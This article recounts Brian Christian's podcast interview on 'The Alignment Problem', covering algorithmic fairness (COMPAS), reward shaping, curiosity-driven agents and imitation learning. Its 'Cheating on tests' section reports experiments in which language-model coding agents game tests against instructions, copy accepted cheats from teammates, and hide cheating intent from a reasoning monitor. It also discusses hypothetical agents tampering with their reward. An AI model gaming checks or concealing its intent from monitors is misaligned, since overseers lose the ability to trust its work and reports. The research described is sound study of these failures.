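# Brian Christian's 2021 80,000 Hours Podcast interview on "The Alignment Problem"

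## The interview, the book and the history of unfair algorithms

On 5 March 2021 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released its 92nd episode, in which Robert Wiblin interviewed the American non-fiction writer Brian Christian for almost three hours about his book *The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values*. W. W. Norton had published the book in October 2020. Christian studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University and became a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2012. Wiblin was head of research at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to help others the most. *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) includes a full transcript, to which Christian added links to the research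 discussed.

In October 2021, 80,000 Hours announced *Effective Altruism: Ten Global Problems*, a feed of ten old episodes for people new to the movement (*Launching 'Effective Altruism'*, 2021). Christian's interview was its episode on artificial intelligence.

Christian began working full-time on the book in the summer and autumn of 2016. He interviewed about 100 people for it, and recalls in the University of Oxford's *Brian Christian* that he travelled to Oxford many times to meet researchers. He sent the manuscript to his editor in October 2019. By March 2020 the pages had been typeset, and after that he could replace a passage only with one of the same shape on the page. Because production took so long, the book's discussion of language focuses more on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, than on the transformer networks behind GPT-3, the text generator that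 OpenAI released in 2020.

Christian wanted *The Alignment Problem* to describe how researchers were responding to the dangers raised in two earlier books, and to teach readers enough machine learning to follow that work. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how machines much more capable than people could threaten humanity's survival. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) is about how scoring systems were already harming borrowers, job applicants and defendants. Christian told Wiblin that each book had pulled a fire alarm for its own community, and that by 2016 the two communities were beginning to share a research agenda. His book has three parts. "Prophecy" covers systems that classify and predict, with chapters on representation, fairness and transparency. "Agency" covers systems that learn to act in pursuit of rewards. "Normativity" covers systems that learn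 what people want by imitating them, inferring their goals or staying uncertain about those goals.

### Machine learning and the word "alignment"

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, whereas older programs followed rules that a programmer had written. A neural network is one kind of learning system. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and outputs a number that depends on the sum. Warren McCulloch, a neurologist, and Walter Pitts, a homeless teenager with a gift for logic, devised the idea in the early 1940s. Their units either fired or did not, while modern ones give graded outputs. A network needs some nonlinear units, because a stack of purely linear ones can compute only another linear function, so extra layers would add nothing.

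Training usually begins with labelled examples. The network predicts what is in a picture, a program compares the prediction with the label a person supplied, and a method called backpropagation uses calculus to adjust every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. After enough rounds, the network can often label pictures that were not in its training data. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of neural networks in 2012, had roughly 60 million weights, by Christian's recollection, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The risk scores that courts use come from much simpler methods, which also fit weights to past cases but sometimes use only half a dozen weights. At either scale, a flaw in the examples can affect the weights without anyone choosing it.

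The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what its designers or users want. Christian (2020), in *The Alignment Problem*, uses the term broadly, to cover both biased résumé screening and risks to human existence. On the podcast The {Closed} Session, he traced the worry, which predates the term, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In the 1960s, when learning machines could barely play checkers, Wiener warned that disaster would follow if we programmed in a purpose other than the one we truly desire.

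Accounts differ on who named the alignment problem. Christian credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with coining the term in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, write that their own 2014 paper "Corrigibility" introduced the phrase "AI alignment problem". They make this claim in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

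The published paper does not support them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build an AI that would let its programmers correct it or switch it off. The version in the workshop proceedings of January 2015 uses "aligned" twice, both times in passing, and never uses "alignment". An earlier draft may have differed, but when MIRI announced the paper in October 2014, in *New paper* (2014), it still placed the work in "Friendly AI research", its older name for the field. MIRI changed its vocabulary on 23 December, when *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented a report entitled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". That report, quoted in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, defined an aligned system as a smarter-than-human one "that reliably pursues beneficial goals".

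More than a month before that, Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge dated 14 November, that "the value alignment problem" would need solving even for relatively unintelligent systems that work among people. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *AI alignment* credits him with that longer phrase, but a contributor to the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* asked Russell in person and reports that he denied having named the problem. Another thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, cites a 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter. It also includes an argument that Russell never used the word consistently and that most present usage descends from MIRI. On this evidence, Christian's attribution is more accurate than the one to "Corrigibility", though "coined" is too strong for Russell, and MIRI probably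 did more to spread the word. Russell's sentence also supports Christian's broad use of the term, since it covers modest systems as well as superhuman ones.

### The COMPAS dispute

Wiblin's team had prepared questions on "Prophecy", the first third of the book, but he dropped them because time was short and he expected listeners to know its stories from the news. The conversation about the book's contents starts instead with reinforcement learning. Christian had deliberately put the present-day cases first to lead into the later ones. By skipping them, the interview left out the book's central example of an unfair algorithm and a related mathematical result that complicates any simple idea of making a system do what people want.

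COMPAS is a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Built by the company Northpointe, now called Equivant, it gives each person a score from 1 to 10 based on questionnaire answers and criminal records. Race is not among the questions. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014. They checked who faced new charges within two years, and counted scores that the company described as medium or high as high risk.

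COMPAS overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled 45% of Black defendants high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants low risk, compared with 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

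William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied for Northpointe the same year, in *COMPAS Risk Scales*. They argued that ProPublica had asked the wrong question, because a judge who looks at a score does not yet know who will reoffend and needs the score to mean the same thing for every defendant. By that test COMPAS did fairly well even on ProPublica's numbers. About 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants it labelled high risk went on to reoffend.

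Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why both sides could have their figures right. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any group of people and any tool that sorts them into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the share of the group who go on to reoffend, or the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share who reoffend among the people whom the tool labels high risk.
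- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share whom the tool labelled high risk among the people who do not reoffend.

The identity follows from counting. Reoffenders whom the tool correctly labels high risk make up a fraction p × (1−FNR) of the group. For every correct high-risk label there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the fraction of the group wrongly labeled high risk. These people all belong to the fraction 1−p who do not reoffend, so dividing by 1−p gives the false positive rate.

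Suppose a tool meets Northpointe's standard for two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 in each, and also misses the same share of reoffenders in each, an FNR of 0.35. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool catches 325 of them, and since they make up 60% of everyone labeled high-risk, it also wrongly labels about 217 people, or 43% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The tool catches 260 of them and wrongly labels about 173 of the other 600, or 29%. The difference in false positive rates comes entirely from the base rates. A designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 29% at the same PPV, but the tool would then miss about 57% of that group's reoffenders.

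The base rates in ProPublica's data were close to these, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The real gap in false positive rates was wider than in the example because COMPAS also missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, and under the identity a lower FNR means a higher FPR.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had reached a parallel result for scores that express a probability. They wanted a score to have three properties. Among people with a score of, say, 30%, about 30% should reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The average score of those who reoffend should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of those who do not. They proved that no score can have all three properties unless the groups' base rates are equal or the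 predictions are perfect, and that even coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. COMPAS is far from perfect, since it is right only about 65% of the time. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, matched that accuracy with a formula that used only a person's age and number of previous convictions.

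The Broward numbers call for caution because a new charge reflects what police and prosecutors did as well as what the defendant did. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the measured base rates exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a score that predicts charges equally well for both can still misstate who is dangerous. Matias Barenstein also found, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), that the journalists had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year dataset. This error inflates the base rates and distorts the predictive values, but it leaves the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica had built its case, essentially unchanged.

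The theorems still hold, but later research has changed what people conclude from them. Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests the criteria with a thought experiment. Each person carries a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm predicts heads or tails from that bias alone. Hedden argues that this is unfair to no one, yet if people with different coins sit in different rooms, the error rates differ between the rooms. He concludes that unequal error rates do not by themselves show unfairness, but that the thought experiment does not rule out requiring a score to mean the same thing in each group. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add the practical objection that rules forcing error rates to match can leave the disadvantaged group itself worse off.

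These arguments favour Northpointe's standard over ProPublica's, but they do not show that COMPAS is fair. A score can mean the same thing for everyone and still be crude or based on biased records. The conflict between fairness criteria is also not always as sharp as the theorems suggest. Andrew Bell and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed small differences between groups where the theorems demand exact equality, and on five real datasets found many models that nearly met several criteria together. How much this helps depends on how far apart the base rates are. Ben Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks the debate should start with what a court does with a high score, since a false positive harms a defendant much less if it leads to help with getting to court than if it leads to detention.

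Choosing between the criteria is therefore partly a moral decision, and better engineering cannot remove the need to make it. This matters for alignment because what people want may include demands that no system can meet at the same time.

### Photographs and job applications

Other failures in the book's first part have more to do with the examples a system learned from. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised and removed the label, without showing that it had fixed the classifier. Three years later, *Wired* found that searching Google Photos for gorillas still returned nothing, even in a collection that contained pictures of them.

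In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) found a related weakness in three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. One standard collection of faces for testing such programs was about 80% lighter-skinned, so a program could score well on it and still fail many people. A broader set of pictures is an obvious remedy.

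Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that Amazon had trained a hiring program on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and to downgrade graduates of two women's colleges. Adding more résumés from the same decade would not have fixed the program, because they would have carried the same pattern. Amazon's engineers made the program neutral to those terms but could not be sure it wouldn't find other ways to sort candidates unfairly, and the company disbanded the team.

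## Designing rewards, and how they go wrong

Amazon's hiring program failed because it learned from examples of what people had done. In reinforcement learning, a system needs no examples of correct behaviour. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The designer writes only the reward function, which assigns points to what happens in the system's environment. Most of the failures in this part of the book start with that function.

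### Learning from a change in the forecast

Researchers call the learning system an agent. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current state, such as the position on a chessboard, and takes an action. The action leads to a new state, and the reward function returns a number, which is often zero. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to collect more total reward.

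The reward often comes long after the actions that earned it. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, gives the example of a program learning to balance a bicycle. It turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back again. When the bicycle falls over, the program receives a penalty that doesn't show which turn was the mistake.

Delayed effects matter commercially too. Christian says that social media companies used to send whichever notification they predicted a user was most likely to tap, but people grew tired of the notifications and switched them off. Under reinforcement learning, a user who switches them off six notifications from now will yield no more points, and that loss counts against the notifications that led to it. According to Christian, Facebook uses reinforcement learning this way, with the same architecture that DeepMind, Google's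 AI laboratory, used to play Atari games.

Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, lets an agent learn before the final result is in. The agent keeps an estimate, V(s), of the total reward it can expect from state s onwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s′ is the state that follows s, and r is the reward received on the way there.
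- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.
- α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves.

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it expects one step later.

Christian's example is a weather forecast. On Monday the forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Friday, and on Tuesday only 60%. If rain on Friday counts as a reward of 1, with no reward before then, and the discount factor γ is 1 and the learning rate α is 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Half of that is −0.1, so Monday's estimate drops to 70%. The forecaster will start from 70% the next time a Monday looks the same, having learned something without waiting for Friday. A chess player can likewise learn from a blunder as soon as the opponent replies, even if the opponent later makes a worse blunder and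 loses.

### Dopamine

One of Christian's favourite stories in the history of science starts in the 1970s and 1980s, when neuroscientists began recording single dopamine neurons. When a monkey reached into a bin and unexpectedly found a piece of fruit, the neurons fired in a burst. After the monkey had found fruit many times, the burst disappeared, though the monkey still wanted the fruit. The signal was evidently not reward itself, and simple surprise did not explain the firing either.

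Peter Dayan, who had worked on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and his colleagues at the Salk Institute recognised the prediction error in the neurons' firing. If the fruit has a value of 1, a monkey that expects nothing has an error of 1 − 0 = 1 when it finds some, and the neurons fire in a burst. Once a signal reliably precedes the fruit, the monkey expects 1 and gets 1, so the error is zero. The burst now comes at the signal, because nothing before it lets the monkey predict it. If the fruit then fails to appear, the error is −1, and firing drops below its usual rate. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in the 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague followed this pattern.

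Christian told Wiblin that this is "still the accepted story" of what dopamine does. Dudhabhate and Costa count the core observation among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, and there is also causal evidence. An animal that already knows one cue predicts food normally learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because the food is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue.

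The wider theory is less settled than Christian's phrase suggests. Dopamine neurons that connect to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many show nothing like a prediction error. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine keeps rising as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The standard model does not predict this, though a modified version can reproduce it. According to a rival theory, ANCCR, the brain looks back from each reward for its likely causes. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports a difference in timing that supports ANCCR. The dopamine response to a cue appeared after about 25 trials in which the reward was missing, but the dip for a missing reward took about 107 such trials. In the standard model, the two develop together or the dip comes first.

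The dispute is unresolved. Qian and colleagues reported an experiment that favoured forward-looking prediction over ANCCR, but *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that they overlooked the possibility that animals treat different cues for the same reward as one cue. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, still call temporal difference learning the dominant framework, but propose an alternative because some of its predictions fail. It would therefore have been safer to call temporal difference learning the "leading theory" than the "accepted story".

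### The bicycle that rode in circles

An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never reach it by chance, and so never learn anything. An old remedy is shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to guide the learner towards the goal. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained rats to press a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it.

Jette Randløv and her supervisor Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, tried shaping on a simulated bicycle. The agent received the bicycle's lean, the angle of its handlebars, and how fast each was changing. It could twist the handlebars and shift its weight. Randløv reports that the agent took about 500 falls to learn to balance. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) point out in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* that riding to a destination was harder, because the agent had to balance and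 steer towards a particular place at once. They therefore rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. As a result, the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Christian says the program rides "in circles as quickly as possible". The speed is probably an embellishment, since the controls Randløv describes include no pedals. But Christian correctly explains that the program circled because it earned points for the half of each circle that headed towards the goal.

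Suppose the bicycle rides a lap that starts 10 metres from the goal, passes points 9, 10 and 11 metres away, and returns to the start. If the designer gives 1 point for each step closer, the moves from 10 to 9 and from 11 to 10 earn 2 points a lap, and the bicycle can repeat the lap forever. If the designer also subtracts 1 point for each step away, the other two moves cancel the gain and a lap earns 0.

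Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this repair into a theorem in 1999. The designer gives every state a potential, Φ(s), which might be minus the distance to the goal. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward. They proved that any policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa. With γ equal to 1, the agent gains each state's potential on arriving there and loses it on leaving, so the extra reward for a whole journey depends only on where the journey starts and ends. Discounting changes the sums but not the conclusion. In every case shaping lowers the long-run value of each action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and their ranking stays the same. If γ is 1, the proof also needs every run to end eventually, in a final state with zero potential.

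The guarantee covers the policy an agent should end up with, but not how quickly the agent learns it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for common learning methods the extra rewards have the same effect as adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates. The potentials therefore act as a first guess about which states are promising, and a poor guess can slow learning down. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but finding those values would require solving the original problem.

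Christian summarises the lesson as rewarding "states of the environment, not actions of the agent". This is a useful rule of thumb, but it is looser than the theorem. A bicycle that earned a point for every second spent near the goal could keep collecting points by staying there. The theorem instead rewards changes in a state's potential, so *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, treats rewarding a state's current value as a separate method. Rewards can also depend on actions. Wiewiora and two colleagues extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, and Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, found a way to convert any reward for actions into this safe form. They tested it on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with the goal in the bottom right corner. An agent that simply earned points for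 moving right or down got worse with practice because it discovered a loop. An agent given the converted reward learned faster than one given no reward for moving right or down.

Christian's example from family life has the same looseness. His friend Tom Griffiths praised his small daughter for sweeping the floor, so she tipped the rubbish back out and swept it up again for more praise. Christian says that Griffiths should have praised the clean floor instead of the sweeping. But the girl could have earned that praise twice in the same way, unless she lost as much praise for dirtying the floor as she had gained for cleaning it.

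### Creatures that would not leave the trees

The theorem ensures that an agent stays faithful to its original reward function, but not that this function rewards the right thing. Dave Ackley and Michael Littman explored the second problem in a simulation in the early 1990s. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid, where they could eat, hide from monsters and reproduce. Each creature inherited a randomly mutated mixture of its parents' reward functions and spent its life learning to get more of what that mixture rewarded.

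Evolution favors reward functions that produce surviving offspring, even if they aren't sensible. Creatures rewarded for any food sometimes ate everything around them and then starved. The most successful creatures were rewarded only for food they approached from the north or south. This arbitrary restriction stopped them from eating too fast.

Some creatures found it rewarding to be near trees, which happened to shelter them from the monsters. With age they became so good at staying near trees that they never left, and they starved. Ackley called this "tree senility". Natural selection didn't eliminate this behavior, because by then the creatures were too old to reproduce.

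The creatures' reward functions had not changed since birth, so the harm came entirely from their growing skill. A designer who had watched only young creatures would have concluded that a liking for trees was a good proxy for safety. This toy world cannot show how often real systems behave this way, but it does show why good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a stronger one with the same goal. Christian drew a different lesson, that researchers should study how a system behaves throughout training and not only at the end, because a learner in the real world can hurt people while it is still learning.

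After the bicycle example, Wiblin remarked that fixing one fault in a reward seems to expose another, and Christian compared designing rewards to whack-a-mole. Russell has concluded that people should stop writing rewards by hand, and Christian thinks that is generally right.

### Rewards for curiosity

Shaping also requires someone to know the way to the goal. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* became a well-known test of what an agent can do without that help. The player must climb a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, jump a chasm, swing on a rope, dodge an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a key worth 100 points. The player earns no points before that, and random play almost never gets that far.

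DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing agent scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Christian told Wiblin that the agent could play 60 games, most of them at a superhuman level. In their *Nature* paper, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues tested it on 49. In 29 of those, it achieved more than 75% of a professional tester's score, their threshold for human-level play. Christian's contrast still holds, since the same program far outscored the tester at pinball and boxing but scored no points in this game.

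People have no such trouble, partly because they want to see what is in the next room. Christian mentions that rats will cross an electrified floor to look at a new place, and that babies a few weeks old prefer to look at things they have not seen before. A group at DeepMind gave an agent a similar motive by giving it extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. A statistical model estimated how often the agent had already seen similar screens, and the bonus shrank as that estimate grew.

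Christian said that with the bonus the agent "can now play most of the game", but a 2016 paper by Marc Bellemare and colleagues supports a smaller claim. After 50 million frames, the agent had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first of three levels, compared with 2 for an agent without the bonus. This was a large gain from a reward with no built-in information about ladders or keys, but the agent left most of the game unexplored.

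Novelty can also be a bad proxy. Researchers from OpenAI and Berkeley put a television screen on a wall of a maze that their curiosity-driven agent was supposed to escape. As soon as the agent saw the screen, it stopped to watch, because the changing pictures were more novel than the corridors. Another Berkeley group tried to remove such distractions by training a network to work out from two successive frames which action the player had taken between them. The network tends to ignore things the player cannot influence, because they don't help with that task. Christian did not think the field had a unified solution.

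Curiosity led two agents to cooperate in Pong, a simple game of table tennis. They earned rewards only for novelty, and losing a point returned them to the familiar starting position, so they kept up longer and longer rallies at odd angles. Christian recalled that one rally went on until the emulator broke and filled the screen with random rubbish.

In about 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered theoretical agents with unlimited computing power and asked which of them would tamper with their own source of reward. In Christian's basketball example, a fairly intelligent agent rewarded for a high score learns to play well, but a superintelligent one might rewire the scoreboard. Of the designs Ring and Orseau considered, only an agent that seeks knowledge seemed to avoid this problem, because falsifying what it saw would cut it off from the world it was trying to learn about.

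Wiblin asked whether such an agent could feed itself random images and be surprised forever. The television experiment shows that this can happen to practical systems, which often reward whatever is hard to predict. Orseau had recognised the same weakness in a theoretical agent that flips coins endlessly because it mistakes the results for a pattern it has yet to discover. With Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, he later defined an agent that does not count noise as information, though it is also a mathematical ideal.

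Christian had also asked Orseau whether the agent might knock itself on the head, forget everything and enjoy learning it again. Christian told Wiblin that the design is "by no means fool-proof". More importantly, an agent that never deceives itself can still be dangerous to others. It might dig up the Earth to see what is in the core, or take the solar system apart to build a telescope.

### Cheating on tests

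Rewiring a scoreboard was a thought experiment in 2011, but language models that write software now do something similar. Developers often judge the models' code with automated tests, and a program can pass a test without doing its job, for instance by checking for the test's input and returning the expected answer. This is reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

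*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) measured how often current models do this and whether they pick it up from one another. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of one of six commercial models. The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to modify the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the fault.

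Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams whose members could read one another's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any submissions to read. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

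The next experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The rise from 7% to 94% may not come entirely from seeing accepted cheats, since the first column shows that gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 44% of these cases with none in view. Even so, a single example made a large difference in all three models.

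Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code still contained a way to pass. An honest teammate's warning in the chat worked better before anyone had marked the cheat as accepted, when 20% of agents cheated despite the warning, than after an acceptance, when 82% did.

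Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These figures come from experiments in which honest work could not pass, and in most of them Vaid had planted the first cheat, so they don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary programming. The models were also not learning from rewards during the experiments, since their weights stayed fixed. Training against cheating can fail too. In 2025 work that Vaid cites, Bowen Baker and colleagues included in the reward a penalty from a monitor that read the model's reasoning for signs of cheating. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning,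 much as Christian's whack-a-mole comparison would suggest.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but one good result doesn't show which company's models are more reliable. In another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

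## Learning goals from people

Russell and Christian think people should stop writing rewards by hand. Machines would then need another source for their goals, and in "Normativity", Christian turns to people.

### Copying a driver

Imitation learning trains a system to copy a demonstrator's actions. The system learns a policy without a reward function, using examples that pair each situation with the action the demonstrator took.

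Christian's main example is ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a vehicle. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes the first version, which he trained on simulated pictures of roads. Busier roads would have needed far more elaborate simulations, so he let the network learn from a human driver instead. The version in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* turned a 30-by-32-pixel camera image into a steering direction. A person drove a converted van at about 4 miles an hour while a program adjusted the network's weights to match the driver's steering. After five minutes, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

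Christian told Wiblin that ALVINN later steered a military Hummer for two hours between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie, early on a Sunday morning. *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System* (Pomerleau, 1994) reports drives of more than 90 miles without human intervention, which fits Christian's account. ALVINN only kept the vehicle in its lane and did not control the accelerator or the brakes.

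Christian calls the weakness of this method cascading errors. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data contain no examples of steering back to it. Once the network misjudges a bend, the camera shows the road at an angle that wasn't in the training data, and the next steering command is likely to be worse.

Pomerleau had already noticed this problem and found a fix. His software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van had strayed or turned, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. This works when a programmer can foresee the errors and work out the corrections. It did not help a network that had learned to follow a dirt road using the ditch on its right as a guide. On the way back the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side. Rare events also caused trouble. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for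 Autonomous Robot Driving* notes that a four-minute training run contains few or no passing cars, and that the network could drive erratically when one appeared.

### DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a more general remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first copies an expert's demonstrations. Then it acts for itself, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it encounters, including those it reached by mistake. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

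Suppose a plain copy of an expert errs with probability ε at each step of a T-step task. In the worst case, one mistake causes errors at every later step. Each step then has a chance ε of causing up to T errors, so the limit is εT² extra errors. DAgger's limit is roughly uεT, where u is the most errors a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the limits are 100 errors and 1 error. The limit of 100 guarantees nothing, because a 100-step task can't have more than 100 errors. A copy that failed at every step after its first mistake would average about 37 errors.

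DAgger's better limit depends on three assumptions. An expert must be available to label whatever situations the learner reaches. The learner must be able to match the expert closely in those situations, because this ε applies to them. Mistakes must also be recoverable. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in video games, where a fall does no harm. In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a program trained only to copy a human expert did not improve when given more of the expert's laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. Wiblin and Christian describe DAgger as a person and a program swapping control of a car. In the paper, swapping is optional, and it made little difference in *Super Mario Bros.*, where Mario travelled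 an average distance of 3,030 with some swapping and 2,980 without it.

Later theory has narrowed the case against plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises the learner for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, the upper limit on its error grows with T rather than T². Without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on this.

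Steering is harder to copy because a steering angle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that, in such cases, the errors of a simple, smooth copy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles on its own after a disturbance. Plain copying avoids this growth if the demonstrations vary enough. Pomerleau's shifted images added variety crudely. Committing to several actions at a time also helped in the paper's simulations.

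Researchers have returned to DAgger to train language models that carry out long tasks. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, had a larger model correct a small one as it tried to repair software. The small model went on to solve 27.3% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 23.4% for the best of the other training methods they tried. Cascading errors may not be the only problem for such models, though. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) examined training in which the teacher scores the student's output but never acts. When the researchers let the teacher take over late in a task, at the points where the two models disagreed most, it did better than the student in every environment, so the student's mistakes had not led to situations the teacher couldn't handle.

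### What children copy

Christian thinks people learn much of their behaviour by imitation. He told Wiblin that babies can copy adults' facial expressions within about 45 minutes of birth, and that this ability is "utterly hardwired". The evidence is weaker than his claim suggests. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found that they were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing a different one. Andrew Meltzoff, whose experiments in the 1970s had started the field, disputed that analysis. A 2021 meta-analysis by Jacqueline Davis and colleagues found that babies did imitate on average, but the size of the effect depended on which research group had run the study.

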